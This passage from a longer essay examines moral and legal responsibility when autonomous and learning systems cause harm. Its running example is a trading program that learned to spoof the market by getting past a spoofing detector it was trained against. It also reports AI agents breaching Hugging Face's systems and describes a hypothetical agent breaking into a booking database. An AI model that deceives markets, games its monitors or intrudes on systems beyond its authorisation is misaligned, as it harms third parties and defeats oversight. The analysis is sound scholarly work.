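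He then adds a premise that Matthias does not use, that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths. Killing enemies when nobody can answer for it, he argues, treats them like vermin. He concludes that a weapon is unethical to use if it typically leaves nobody to blame, even though every war includes some accidents that are nobody's fault. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility for what happens in battle and can do the same for autonomous weapons.

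Sparrow's comparison with parents is open to a more direct reply. Parents stop being responsible because their child has become an adult who can answer for his or her own actions. If the aircraft is like an adult child, it can be responsible and there is no gap. If it isn't, a young child is the better comparison. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of an officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, who knew this might happen and could not control it once the child had the gun. Sparrow expects even very advanced weapons to be too independent for anyone to blame the officer but not independent enough to take the blame themselves. He needs to explain why independence would excuse the officer before it made the weapon responsible, when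 this does not happen with children.

John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that after a serious harm, people usually want a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. If a machine did the harm and no person deserves punishment for it, that wish has no proper target, a mismatch he called a retribution gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his warning in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people may then look for a scapegoat. The surgeons and drivers in moral crumple zones are obvious candidates, and so is the junior trader who was watching the alerts.

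### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Nobody at the trading firm could have foreseen the particular orders that did the damage, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that they did not need to foresee them to be responsible. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon does not know when or where it might kill a civilian, but does know that it might. A commander who has never thought about this should have, because considering what could go wrong is part of the job. The chapter concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility if even the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

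Matthias rejected a reply like this in a footnote. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts are known to run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But an error rate can matter to responsibility without predicting individual errors. Even on the back streets, the delivery robot described earlier would hit about 10 people in 1,000 trips. Its makers cannot know whom it will hit, but they can be almost certain that it will hit someone. Similarly, a person who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road can't use not knowing which car the bricks would hit as an excuse.

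Whether a "kind" of harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it, from "the program might do something bad," which is always foreseeable, to "the program will cancel 40 buy orders at 10:42," which never is. A reasonable test is whether a careful person could have used the description to decide what to do. "Something bad" is too vague to suggest any particular precaution, but "a program that learns from its profits may learn to spoof" suggests several, and that warning was published with Byrd's experiments. By this test, the firm foresaw the kind of harm, since it had installed a detector for it. A more expert firm might also have foreseen that training against a detector rewards whatever the detector misses.

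A less careful firm might never have heard that programs can learn to spoof. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes two views of when people are to blame for what they do in ignorance. Michael Zimmerman holds that they are to blame only if their ignorance comes from an earlier act they knew was wrong. An engineer who deliberately skipped a safety review would be to blame for what it would have revealed, but one who never thought of holding a review would not. George Sher holds that people can be to blame without realising that they are acting wrongly, if their ignorance comes from their own beliefs and dispositions. An engineer who was too incurious to ask what the program might learn could then be to blame. Zimmerman's view leaves more harm with nobody to blame, because people building a new system are probably more likely to overlook a question than to avoid it knowingly.

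### Giving up control by delegating

Matthias and Sparrow also require control over events as they unfold. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects this requirement, using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew that a seizure was possible, could weigh that risk against the wish to drive, and chose to drive. A firm that delegates its trading to a program likewise gives up control of each order but keeps control of whether to use the program.

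The example shows that a lack of control at the time is no excuse by itself. It does not show that the trading firm is to blame, because the driver took a risk that probably should not have been taken. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had approved the driving, blame would seem much harsher, even though the driver still knowingly took a risk. The chapter allows for some of this, since it counts people as responsible if they are fitting candidates for punishment, whether or not they are punished. But every driver knows that driving can kill, so if taking a known risk were enough, careful drivers would be candidates for punishment whenever they hit a child who ran out in front of them.

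Another approach is to ask how much control people should keep when a machine acts for them. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, both of which a system can meet without anyone steering it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

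They adapt these conditions from a theory of how people control their own actions. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A machine can fail to respond to the right reasons even when its results are good. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would therefore classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

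The trading program was out of control under the tracking condition well before it spoofed, because nothing in it responded to the firm's reasons for not deceiving people. Its orders responded to profit and to the detector's score, which happened to favour honest trading for two months.

Tracking is therefore a useful standard for designers, since a system can fail it before it hurts anyone. It is less useful for settling blame afterwards. If the firm had good grounds to think that its program tracked honesty, then nobody foresaw that failure either. The standard also depends on whose reasons the system should track. The firm's owners and the regulator may want different things, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to people. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad purpose.

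### The problem of many hands

Tracing an outcome to one person is hard when many people contributed to it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had given the captain no light to show that they were open. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap, because several people were at fault for the disaster and the difficulty is working out how much each was responsible for.

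Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see the two problems as more closely related. In their view, AI adds new versions of an old problem, because long before machines could learn, bureaucracies and companies did harm for which no individual was to blame. An automated car may combine one company's vehicle with a second company's digital systems and a third company's machine learning, and several public agencies regulate it. After a crash, each contributor may have a legitimate excuse, because none could have predicted how the parts would behave together.

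When many people contribute to a harm, whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether they made small mistakes or none. Suppose ten people at the trading firm each skipped a check that had a 10% chance of revealing the spoofing. If the checks were independent, the firm lost a 65% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Each person's check would probably have found nothing, but all ten were still at fault. If all ten had done their checks and found nothing, none of them would have been at fault. A firm can guard against the first situation by making one person responsible for ensuring that all the checks happen. That person's failure to do so would be a serious fault and easy to trace.

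### Whether the program could be responsible

If the program itself were responsible, the third step of Matthias's argument would be false. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders seem at first to support this objection. In 2004 they proposed that something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which its state changes. On their account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, whether or not it has a mind. The trading program would be a moral agent by this definition.

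Floridi and Sanders separate being the source of a wrong from being responsible for it, and claim only that mindless machines can be the source. This lets people judge a program's conduct as wrong, and correct or delete the program, without first finding a person at fault. Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, the traders who lost $3 million still have nobody to blame.

Goetze cites Deborah Johnson's reply that computer systems cannot be moral agents "by themselves". Her main reason is that they have no intentions of their own, although they carry out those of the people who design and use them. Goetze also discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that systems trained by reinforcement learning may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. If the firm cuts the program's reward for spoofing, for instance, the program will probably spoof less. Goetze objects that this is more like retraining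 a dangerous dog. Blame, unlike a lower reward, treats its target as a member of the moral community who can recognise having done wrong.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect, physically or mentally. It leaves open whether machines could one day meet this condition. If a scientist replaced a person's cells one by one with microchips that did exactly the same work, it is not obvious that the person would ever stop feeling pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

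Language-model agents slightly complicate the question of who should answer for unintended harm, because they can apologise, explain what they did and promise to do better. But they can also apologise for things they did not do if a user insists that they did. Until an agent reliably changes its behaviour when it apologises, its apologies are a poor substitute for an answer from its developer.

### Several gaps, or none worth worrying about

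Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of entities. He may be right that the practice will change, but if it is flexible enough to cover every case, people can also use it to blame the wrong person. It therefore still needs a test of when blame is fair.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify at least four responsibility gaps. The first, in culpability, is the one Matthias described. The second, in moral accountability, arises when people cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software helped to make. The third, in public accountability, arises when a government relies on private software that citizens cannot scrutinise. The fourth, in active responsibility, arises when the people who build or use a system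 are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

Separating these problems helps because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. A compensation fund would pay the traders without explaining anything to them. Software that shows the program's reasoning might explain the spoofing afterwards without showing that anyone could have predicted it. Only the first problem is a gap in Matthias's sense, though. For example, a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis still has a duty to explain it, so the patient has someone to complain to.

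Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also narrow the first gap. They think it is fair to blame a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about blaming the technology's developers, who have less power over such decisions.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will cause some harm for which nobody is culpable, but they do not find this new or alarming. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people still build them. Simpson and Müller ask that a technology reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person small, and fail as seldom as engineers can manage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for a learning system, as engineers do for a bridge, when no comparable standard exists yet. They also object to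 leaving the standard to engineers. Courts once relied on doctors to say what counted as careful medicine, and have been moving away from this partly because professional opinion can reflect the profession's own interests.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, notes that few writers explain why a responsibility gap would be a serious problem, and lists Peter Königs and Danaher among those who deny that it would be. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends a cautious version of this view by examining the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, but a programmer can often fix a hiring algorithm that rejects women even when no one is a candidate for punishment. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, but other practices, such as funerals, also do this.

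Neither substitute would satisfy the traders. Fixing the program keeps that program from doing more harm, but firms that never expect blame have less reason to look for problems before other people lose money. A funeral is just as fitting for someone killed by lightning, so people cannot use one to express that anyone was wronged.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve punishment, but most people would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener uses this reaction to argue for a kind of responsibility that requires no fault, which he calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets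 both conditions, so the child's parents have a right to ask him what happened and whether he was careful, and he has a duty to tell them. If he was careful, a short answer may be enough.

Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver can no longer protect the child, but his reason to protect the child is now a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

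Many people contribute to an autonomous system, and nearly all of them have some obligation to guard against the harm it might do. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He also thinks that sharing responsibility does not always dilute it. If a developer's software and an owner's settings would each have caused a crash alone, the developer and the owner are both fully answerable for it. This abundance creates a dilemma, because victims cannot question everyone, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

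One objection is that owing an explanation is not the kind of responsibility Matthias found missing. Kiener replies that if everyone who contributed has to answer, it is unclear what blame would add, and that blame can still follow if the answers reveal a fault. This reply is persuasive when nobody was at fault. But in practice the answers may not be very useful. The lorry driver can tell the parents what he saw and did, but a hundred engineers could each say sincerely that they had followed the procedure, and the traders would learn little.

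David Enoch holds that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can and should make himself responsible by an act of will. The usual objection is that nobody can create responsibility merely by declaring it. Kiener, who has defended a similar view about autonomous weapons, now replies that the driver was answerable all along, and that by stepping forward he lets others hold him answerable without injustice. When an AI system causes harm, this would ease Kiener's dilemma, because a volunteer cannot complain of being singled out arbitrarily.

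Goetze reaches a similar conclusion from family life. If a small child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up, although they did not pour it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement and argues that computing professionals have it with the systems they develop, so they should take responsibility for the harm those systems cause even when they are not to blame for it.

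Goetze prefers moral entanglement to solutions that create new rules. Strict liability could settle who pays, but not whether anyone is morally responsible. A professional code could hold engineers accountable, but they may reasonably ask why it should be them. Moral entanglement gives them a reason. It also applies to credit, so developers who say they could not predict their system's behaviour well enough to answer for its harm should not take credit for its successes either.

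The comparison with parents fits a firm better than it fits the firm's individual programmers. Parents are usually still present after the accident and can help repair the harm. A programmer who wrote part of the learning algorithm and left the firm two years ago cannot stop the program or repay $3 million, but the firm can stop the program and may be able to repay the money.

### What a constraint does to its designer's responsibility

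Once designers build in a constraint against a harm, they can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The trading firm's detector is evidence that someone at the firm thought about spoofing. The researchers behind the rabbit robot set a limit on how often its cutting current could switch on at the wrong time, so they could not later claim that they had never considered burns.

A constraint also lets the firm choose how much of the remaining risk to accept. Suppose the firm also uses its detector as a runtime check, with two possible settings. The strict setting misses 1% of spoofing attempts but blocks 10% of honest orders, while the loose setting misses 10% of attempts and blocks 1% of honest orders. If the program makes 20 spoofing attempts a year, an expected 0.2 will get through on the strict setting and 2 on the loose one. A firm that picks the loose setting accepts an expected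 1.8 more manipulations a year so that it can place more honest orders, and it can't call the harm unforeseeable when one of them costs other traders money.

The choice may still be defensible. A firm that gave proper weight to the harm to outsiders, chose a reasonable setting and kept checking the results can justify its choice to the traders, and may deserve little or no blame. One of Matthias's own examples illustrates this better than it illustrates a responsibility gap. He describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer, whose makers deliberately let it raise too many false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. He thinks a healthy patient who gets a false alarm cannot justly blame the programmer, provided the program's limits were clear beforehand. But the programmer controlled how the program would tend to fail, and escapes blame because the choice was a good one.

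If constraints are evidence of foresight, a firm might avoid looking for dangers so that it can plead ignorance later. But a firm with no detector should have known better, and should get more blame than one whose detector failed. Sher's view of ignorance supports this. On Zimmerman's view, the firm without a detector may escape blame if it never occurred to anyone there that the system might be dangerous, which is a good reason to require firms to consider the possibility.

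Constraints can also create new responsibilities by changing how other people behave. A surgeon who knows that a robot will halt at the edge of a no-go zone may watch that edge less closely. If the zone fails, a maker that promised it would work should therefore bear more responsibility than one that promised nothing.

None of this moves responsibility to the machine. As Goetze points out, the machine has no moral understanding of the rules that people build into it.

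### Verdicts on the careful trading firm

The main positions give these answers about the firm whose program learned to spoof:

| Position | Is anyone to blame? | What should happen next? |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody | Society must find a way to deal with such cases |
| Floridi and Sanders | The program did wrong but is not responsible | Someone should correct or delete it |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | Those who chose to use the program are candidates for blame, because spoofing was foreseeable | They may face a penalty |
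| Simpson and Müller | Nobody, if the risk was as low as engineers could make it | The firm should keep the risk low for everyone |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Perhaps the managers, if they knew that they could not predict the program well enough | The firm should explain itself and improve its prevention |
| Kiener | Nobody, unless the answers reveal a fault | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against spoofing should answer |
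| Goetze | Nobody | The developers should step forward and help to put things right |

Sparrow's argument depends on what soldiers owe to the people they kill, so it does not apply to this case. Few people think a firm may trade only if someone is to blame for every loss.

Several of these verdicts depend on the firm's decision to let its program go on learning after a month of testing. Because of that decision, the program that spoofed was no longer the one that had passed the test. Matthias would reply that useful machines have to learn while they work. That may be true of lifts in a building whose traffic changes every week, but a trading firm could have stopped the learning before the program went live, and retrained and retested it every few months. If that would have cost the firm little, it was less careful than it looked, and whoever decided to leave the learning on deserves some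 blame for letting an untested program place orders, even without control over the individual orders.

If stopping the learning would have made the program useless, and the firm had good reason to think the risk was small, blame is much harder to justify. The traders would still have lost $3 million to a program that the firm built and ran for its own benefit. They could reasonably expect the firm to tell them what happened without waiting for them to find out. The firm should also give up the $200,000, since it has no good claim to money that its program made by deceiving them.

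## Intent and knowledge in law when software chose the act

Most serious crimes require a particular state of mind as well as a harmful act. The careful trading firm's program chose the orders, but no court can convict a program, so a prosecutor would have to find somebody at the firm who had the required state of mind at the time. That question is narrower than the one the traders who lost $3 million would ask.

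### Four states of mind

Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake makes the same movements as a thief, but the two differ in what they believe and want, and criminal law usually punishes only the thief. Courts can't observe beliefs, so they normally infer them from conduct and circumstances, as Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent*.

The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have followed, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy:

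| State of mind | Meaning | Example at a trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to do the act or bring about the result | A manager orders a program that places false bids |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the act, or practically certain of the result | A trader sees the program spoofing and leaves it running |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager reads that such programs can learn to spoof, and launches one with no safeguards |
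| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but was not | Nobody at the firm asks what the program might learn |

"Intent" in a statute usually means purpose, and sometimes covers knowledge too. The careful firm had neither purpose nor knowledge. It was aware that its program might spoof, but it had installed a detector and order limits, so it is hard to say it disregarded the risk. If a trader had noticed the pattern in the third month and let the program continue because it was making money, that trader would have known about every false order from then on.

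### The gap in the law of spoofing

The US definition of spoofing comes from the Commodity Exchange Act and depends on the trader's plan to withdraw the order. The Act covers futures and other commodity markets, while separate securities laws cover shares. Byrd quotes guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct" is not spoofing. A firm that launches a learning program with no safeguards may therefore be reckless without breaking the Act's ban on spoofing.

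Byrd thinks that spoofing may not currently be a violation when a program does it and nobody meant it to. The offence is placing an order with the intent to cancel it, so a human trader can hardly commit it by accident. A learning program can produce the same sequence of orders without any person intending it. The firm intended the program to make money and gave it the power to cancel orders, which honest market makers also need, but neither decision is an intent to cancel a particular bid.

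The doctrine of wilful blindness closes part of this gap by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Under the Model Penal Code, they must be aware of a "high probability" that the fact is true and must not actually believe it to be false. The doctrine would cover a manager who hears that the program is almost certainly spoofing and tells staff not to look, but not one who suspects a 5% chance and skips a test, because 5% is not a high probability.

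Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could infer awareness when a firm declines to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting, since such tests are feasible. That inference is reasonable if the firm had already seen warning signs. Without them, courts would be treating a failure to investigate as knowledge, which would allow liability for much of the recklessness that the CFTC's guidance excludes.

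### A program designed to cancel

Courts have less difficulty when a person designs the deception. Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that placed small orders on one side of a commodities market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small ones, which then traded. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial court sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

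Much of the evidence about Coscia's intent came from the software. The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "[l]ike a decoy", according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). Quimbee's *United States v. Michael Coscia* lists three events that would stop the large orders from trading in full: a short time passed, somebody accepted part of a large order, or the small orders had all traded. The second is the most revealing, because a trader who wants to buy a thousand contracts has little reason to withdraw the offer when somebody has just sold him fifty.

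Lawful orders can also contain instructions to cancel. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it trades in full immediately. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the court's distinction between lawful orders, which traders cancel only after some later condition occurs, and spoofing orders, which traders never intend to have filled. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since Coscia's programs also waited for conditions, but those conditions covered almost everything that could happen to a large order, including the start of a successful trade.

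This kind of proof requires that someone wrote the rule for cancelling orders. Byrd's program also cancelled orders, but nobody had told it when to cancel or asked it to place decoy orders. An investigator could find a "cancel" action in its code, as in most honest trading programs, without finding that anyone had decided to use it deceptively.

### The programmer who did not share the plan

Prosecutors declined to charge Park but did charge another developer, Jitesh Thakkar. His company wrote trading software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) describes how the case failed. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury then split on two counts of helping Sarao to spoof, with ten of twelve jurors favouring acquittal,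 and the government did not retry him.

The trial's outcome depended on whether Thakkar knew what the software was for. According to Perkins Coie, his defence was that he had never met Sarao in person, and that Sarao had said only that he planned to keep his orders at the back of the book, meaning last in the queue at their price. This feature is useful to a spoofer because other people's orders trade first, but nobody can tell from the code what the customer intends. Thakkar's company earned $24,000 for the work, and Sarao made millions.

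The CFTC had also brought a civil case. It ended in 2020 with an agreement to dismiss the charges against Thakkar, while his company accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay a total of $72,600 (Rosen, 2020).

The developer of a learning program is even harder to hold liable. Thakkar wrote a feature that made spoofing easier, for a customer who had a plan, whereas the supplier of a general learning algorithm writes no such feature, and the customer may have no plan beyond making money. A charge of aiding an offence also requires that somebody commit it. If nobody at the trading firm intended to cancel the orders, there may have been no spoofing for the developer to aid.

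### What an investigator could learn from a trained program

An investigator could still get evidence from a trained program by running it in a simulated market, forcing one of its large buy orders to trade, and seeing whether that improves or worsens the program's results.

Suppose the program loses $30 if somebody accepts the buy order, but gains $50 on shares it is selling if nobody does, and the chance of acceptance is 10%. Placing the order is then worth

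0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $30 = $42

on average, even though a completed purchase would be a loss. An honest bid is normally worth placing because it might be accepted. The test is a fair substitute for asking whether the program "wanted" the order to trade, although it would miss the programs in Cartea and colleagues' model that profit even when their misleading orders are filled.

Language-model agents leave another kind of evidence because they often write out their reasoning. If a trader wrote "I will cancel this bid once my shares sell" in an email, it would be damning. When an agent writes it, the sentence may not describe what caused the order, and even if it does, it doesn't state any person's intent. It is better evidence against a supervisor who read it and did nothing, since it shows what the supervisor knew.

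### Intrusion by an agent acting for a user

Computer-intrusion law raises the same problem and the further question of who did the act. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or by exceeding the access allowed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that a website could shut out another company even when users had willingly given that company their passwords.

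Amazon relied on the same law when it sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stop this. A trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so the case continues.

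The court held that the user accesses Amazon's computers through the assistant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. In September the court left the ruling in place after Amazon asked it to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

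The user's role was clear in this case, but the company did more than the word "tool" suggests. The assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the opinion's conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to examine what a provider does for its users, and thinks a provider could do enough to become the legally relevant actor. He also asks what the ruling means for users, since the person who accessed the site is now the obvious one to sue.

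Treating the user as the one who gained access can separate the act from the state of mind the offence requires. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap hotel, and the agent breaks into a booking company's private database to compare prices. On the court's reasoning, the customer may have accessed the database, but not intentionally, because they did not know the agent would do so. The developer may have known that its agents sometimes break into systems, but it did not access this database, so neither party meets both parts of the offence. The court did not decide such a case, limited its ruling to this assistant's dealings with Amazon, and left open whether Perplexity could face other claims, including in tort.

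### When there was no separate user

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built the agents, launched them and set their task. If the agents were tools, OpenAI looks like the user as well as the developer. That could make OpenAI the party that accessed Hugging Face's computers. But a CFAA claim would still require proof that the access was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted it.

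Several law firms have told clients that no court has decided how to find intent when an AI program causes an intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail. Courts could look for the intent of whoever launched the agents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would then cover a company that told its agents to break in, and a company that watched them do so and let them continue would be at serious risk. A company that found out afterwards would probably not be covered, however careless it had been.

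That result seems lenient because OpenAI staff restarted the evaluations despite warnings. Doing so is evidence of carelessness, or at most recklessness, about what the agents might do next, but it doesn't show that anyone intended an attack on Hugging Face.

### Inferring intent from what the system does

Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, think courts can often avoid the search for a human thought. In their view, intent in law has always been a way of allocating responsibility, and courts already attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

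- **Autonomy:** how far the system's behaviour departs from what a person directed
- **Persistence:** whether it keeps pursuing a goal when obstacles get in the way
- **Reliance:** whether its design leads people to trust it
- **Opacity:** how hard it is to explain or reconstruct what it did
- **Context:** whether it works in a risky field or with vulnerable people

Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. In 50 trials, coding agents faced a series of failures that made their task harder. Some gave up, but none replaced the assigned goal, and they usually changed methods rather than repeating a failed command. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that their instructions did not mention. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little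 human steering. They present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also gives readers less reason to rely on the results.

The main weakness of the five factors is that they barely distinguish a learning program that spoofs from one that makes the same kind of profit honestly. Both programs choose their own orders, persist in seeking profit, are equally hard to explain and work in finance, but only one has done anything that looks like spoofing. Persistence in seeking profit is some evidence that a program's conduct is directed at making money, but it doesn't show that the program placed a bid in order to cancel it. The simulated-market test is much more informative about that.

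Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, which describes related work with Gervais, reports that average "intentionality scores" for Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6. But persistence may reflect competence as well as intent, since a newer model that gets past more obstacles may simply be a better programmer.

Opacity and context are reasons to want somebody to answer for a system, but they are poor evidence of intent. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system but can't explain it. That may be fair in a claim for compensation, but in a criminal trial it would come close to convicting people because the prosecution could not find out what happened.

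Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They say that a system's conduct might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one, and they refuse to attribute a guilty mind to the machine. As Mondaq notes, the factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test. They are more useful for guiding an investigation than for deciding whether someone committed a crime.

### Attributing a state of mind to the firm

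Companies can be guilty of crimes that require a state of mind. Courts sometimes attribute one employee's intent to the company, and some US courts have combined what different employees knew. At the trading firm, one engineer might know that the program was still learning, a junior trader might have seen its unusual cancellations, and a compliance officer might understand that such a pattern is spoofing. None of them would know that the program was spoofing, but a court that combined their knowledge could find that the firm knew.

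This gives firms a reason to make sure that warnings reach the people who understand them. It can also be harsh on a large company, where a misdirected email may be the only reason nobody saw the danger. It works much better for knowledge than for intent. If a hundred employees each intended only honest trading, a court cannot combine their intentions into an intent to cancel bids.

A bolder approach would treat the program's apparent purpose as the firm's, much as a court might attribute an employee's purpose to the firm. One objection is that this effectively makes the program a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution can apply to one area of law at a time, gives the system no rights, and leaves responsibility with the people and companies behind it. A harder objection to answer is that a program, unlike an employee, may have no state of mind to attribute and may only behave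 as if it had one. A legislature could decide that such behaviour is enough to fine a company, but a judge who took the rule of lenity seriously would probably hesitate to do so without a statute.

### Punishing the decision to deploy

Gervais and Nay consider recklessness more promising because it concerns a choice a person actually made. The prosecutor must show that someone knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and launched the program anyway, but not that anyone wanted the orders cancelled. As researchers run more experiments on how learning systems behave, firms find it harder to say they were unaware of the danger.

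Whether the risk was unjustifiable depends partly on what it would have cost to reduce it. Suppose a manager believes there is a 5% chance that the program will learn to spoof and cost other traders $3 million. The expected loss is $150,000. If stopping the program from learning after launch would cost the firm $20,000, leaving the learning on is hard to justify. If it would cost $1 million, the manager has a better argument, though the firm would still be saving its own money by putting other people's at risk.

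For spoofing, this approach would need a change in the law, since the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless conduct. Legislatures could create an offence of endangerment, which punishes people for exposing others to an unjustifiable risk even if no harm follows. A firm could then be guilty before its program placed any false orders. Gervais and Nay warn that a broad offence of this kind would discourage useful systems. They would rely mostly on civil claims and regulators, with criminal law as a backstop.

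Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a panel in Washington in October 2026 warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its agent broke the law. An offence of reckless deployment would be consistent with that warning if prosecutors had to prove what the developer knew before launch, but not if juries treated the harm itself as proof of that knowledge.

Breach of a duty to supervise would require less proof, because the regulator could show that the firm failed to test its program, keep records or respond to alerts without proving what anyone was thinking. Existing rules on order limits and testing for trading firms largely work this way. To avoid creating another moral crumple zone, the duty should fall on the people who can afford the safeguards and can switch the program off.

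### Defining manipulation by its effect

The gap in spoofing law would mostly disappear if manipulation were defined as creating a false picture of supply and demand, regardless of intent. The careful firm's program would then count as manipulating the market, as would the programs in Cartea and colleagues' model that profit when their misleading orders are filled.

It is hard to decide which orders give a false picture of the market. A pension fund that really wants 100,000 shares also unbalances the order book and may move the price. A market maker that cancels most of its bids as prices change can leave a record that looks much like a spoofer's. Nandi and colleagues' detector sometimes misclassified such trading as spoofing, and a legal definition based on patterns of orders could do the same, with much worse consequences for the firm.

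Much of the legal distinction between these cases currently depends on intent. The Seventh Circuit rejected Coscia's argument that the ban on spoofing was unconstitutionally vague, partly because the intent requirement limits whom the government can prosecute. Removing that requirement to catch learned spoofing would weaken one of the court's reasons for upholding the law.

A definition by effect is easier to defend if it leads only to civil remedies and lets a firm show that it had an honest reason for its orders. A mistaken finding would then cost a firm money, but nobody would go to prison for orders no one had planned. The careful firm would have to give up its $200,000 because its program misled other traders, even if no one at the firm had intended to cancel a bid.

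## Legal liability of developers, deployers and users

A victim seeking compensation rather than a conviction usually does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. But the victim must fit the facts into one of a few recognised claims, which lawyers developed for human conduct and ordinary goods. Nobody can sue the machine, so every claim is against a person or a company.

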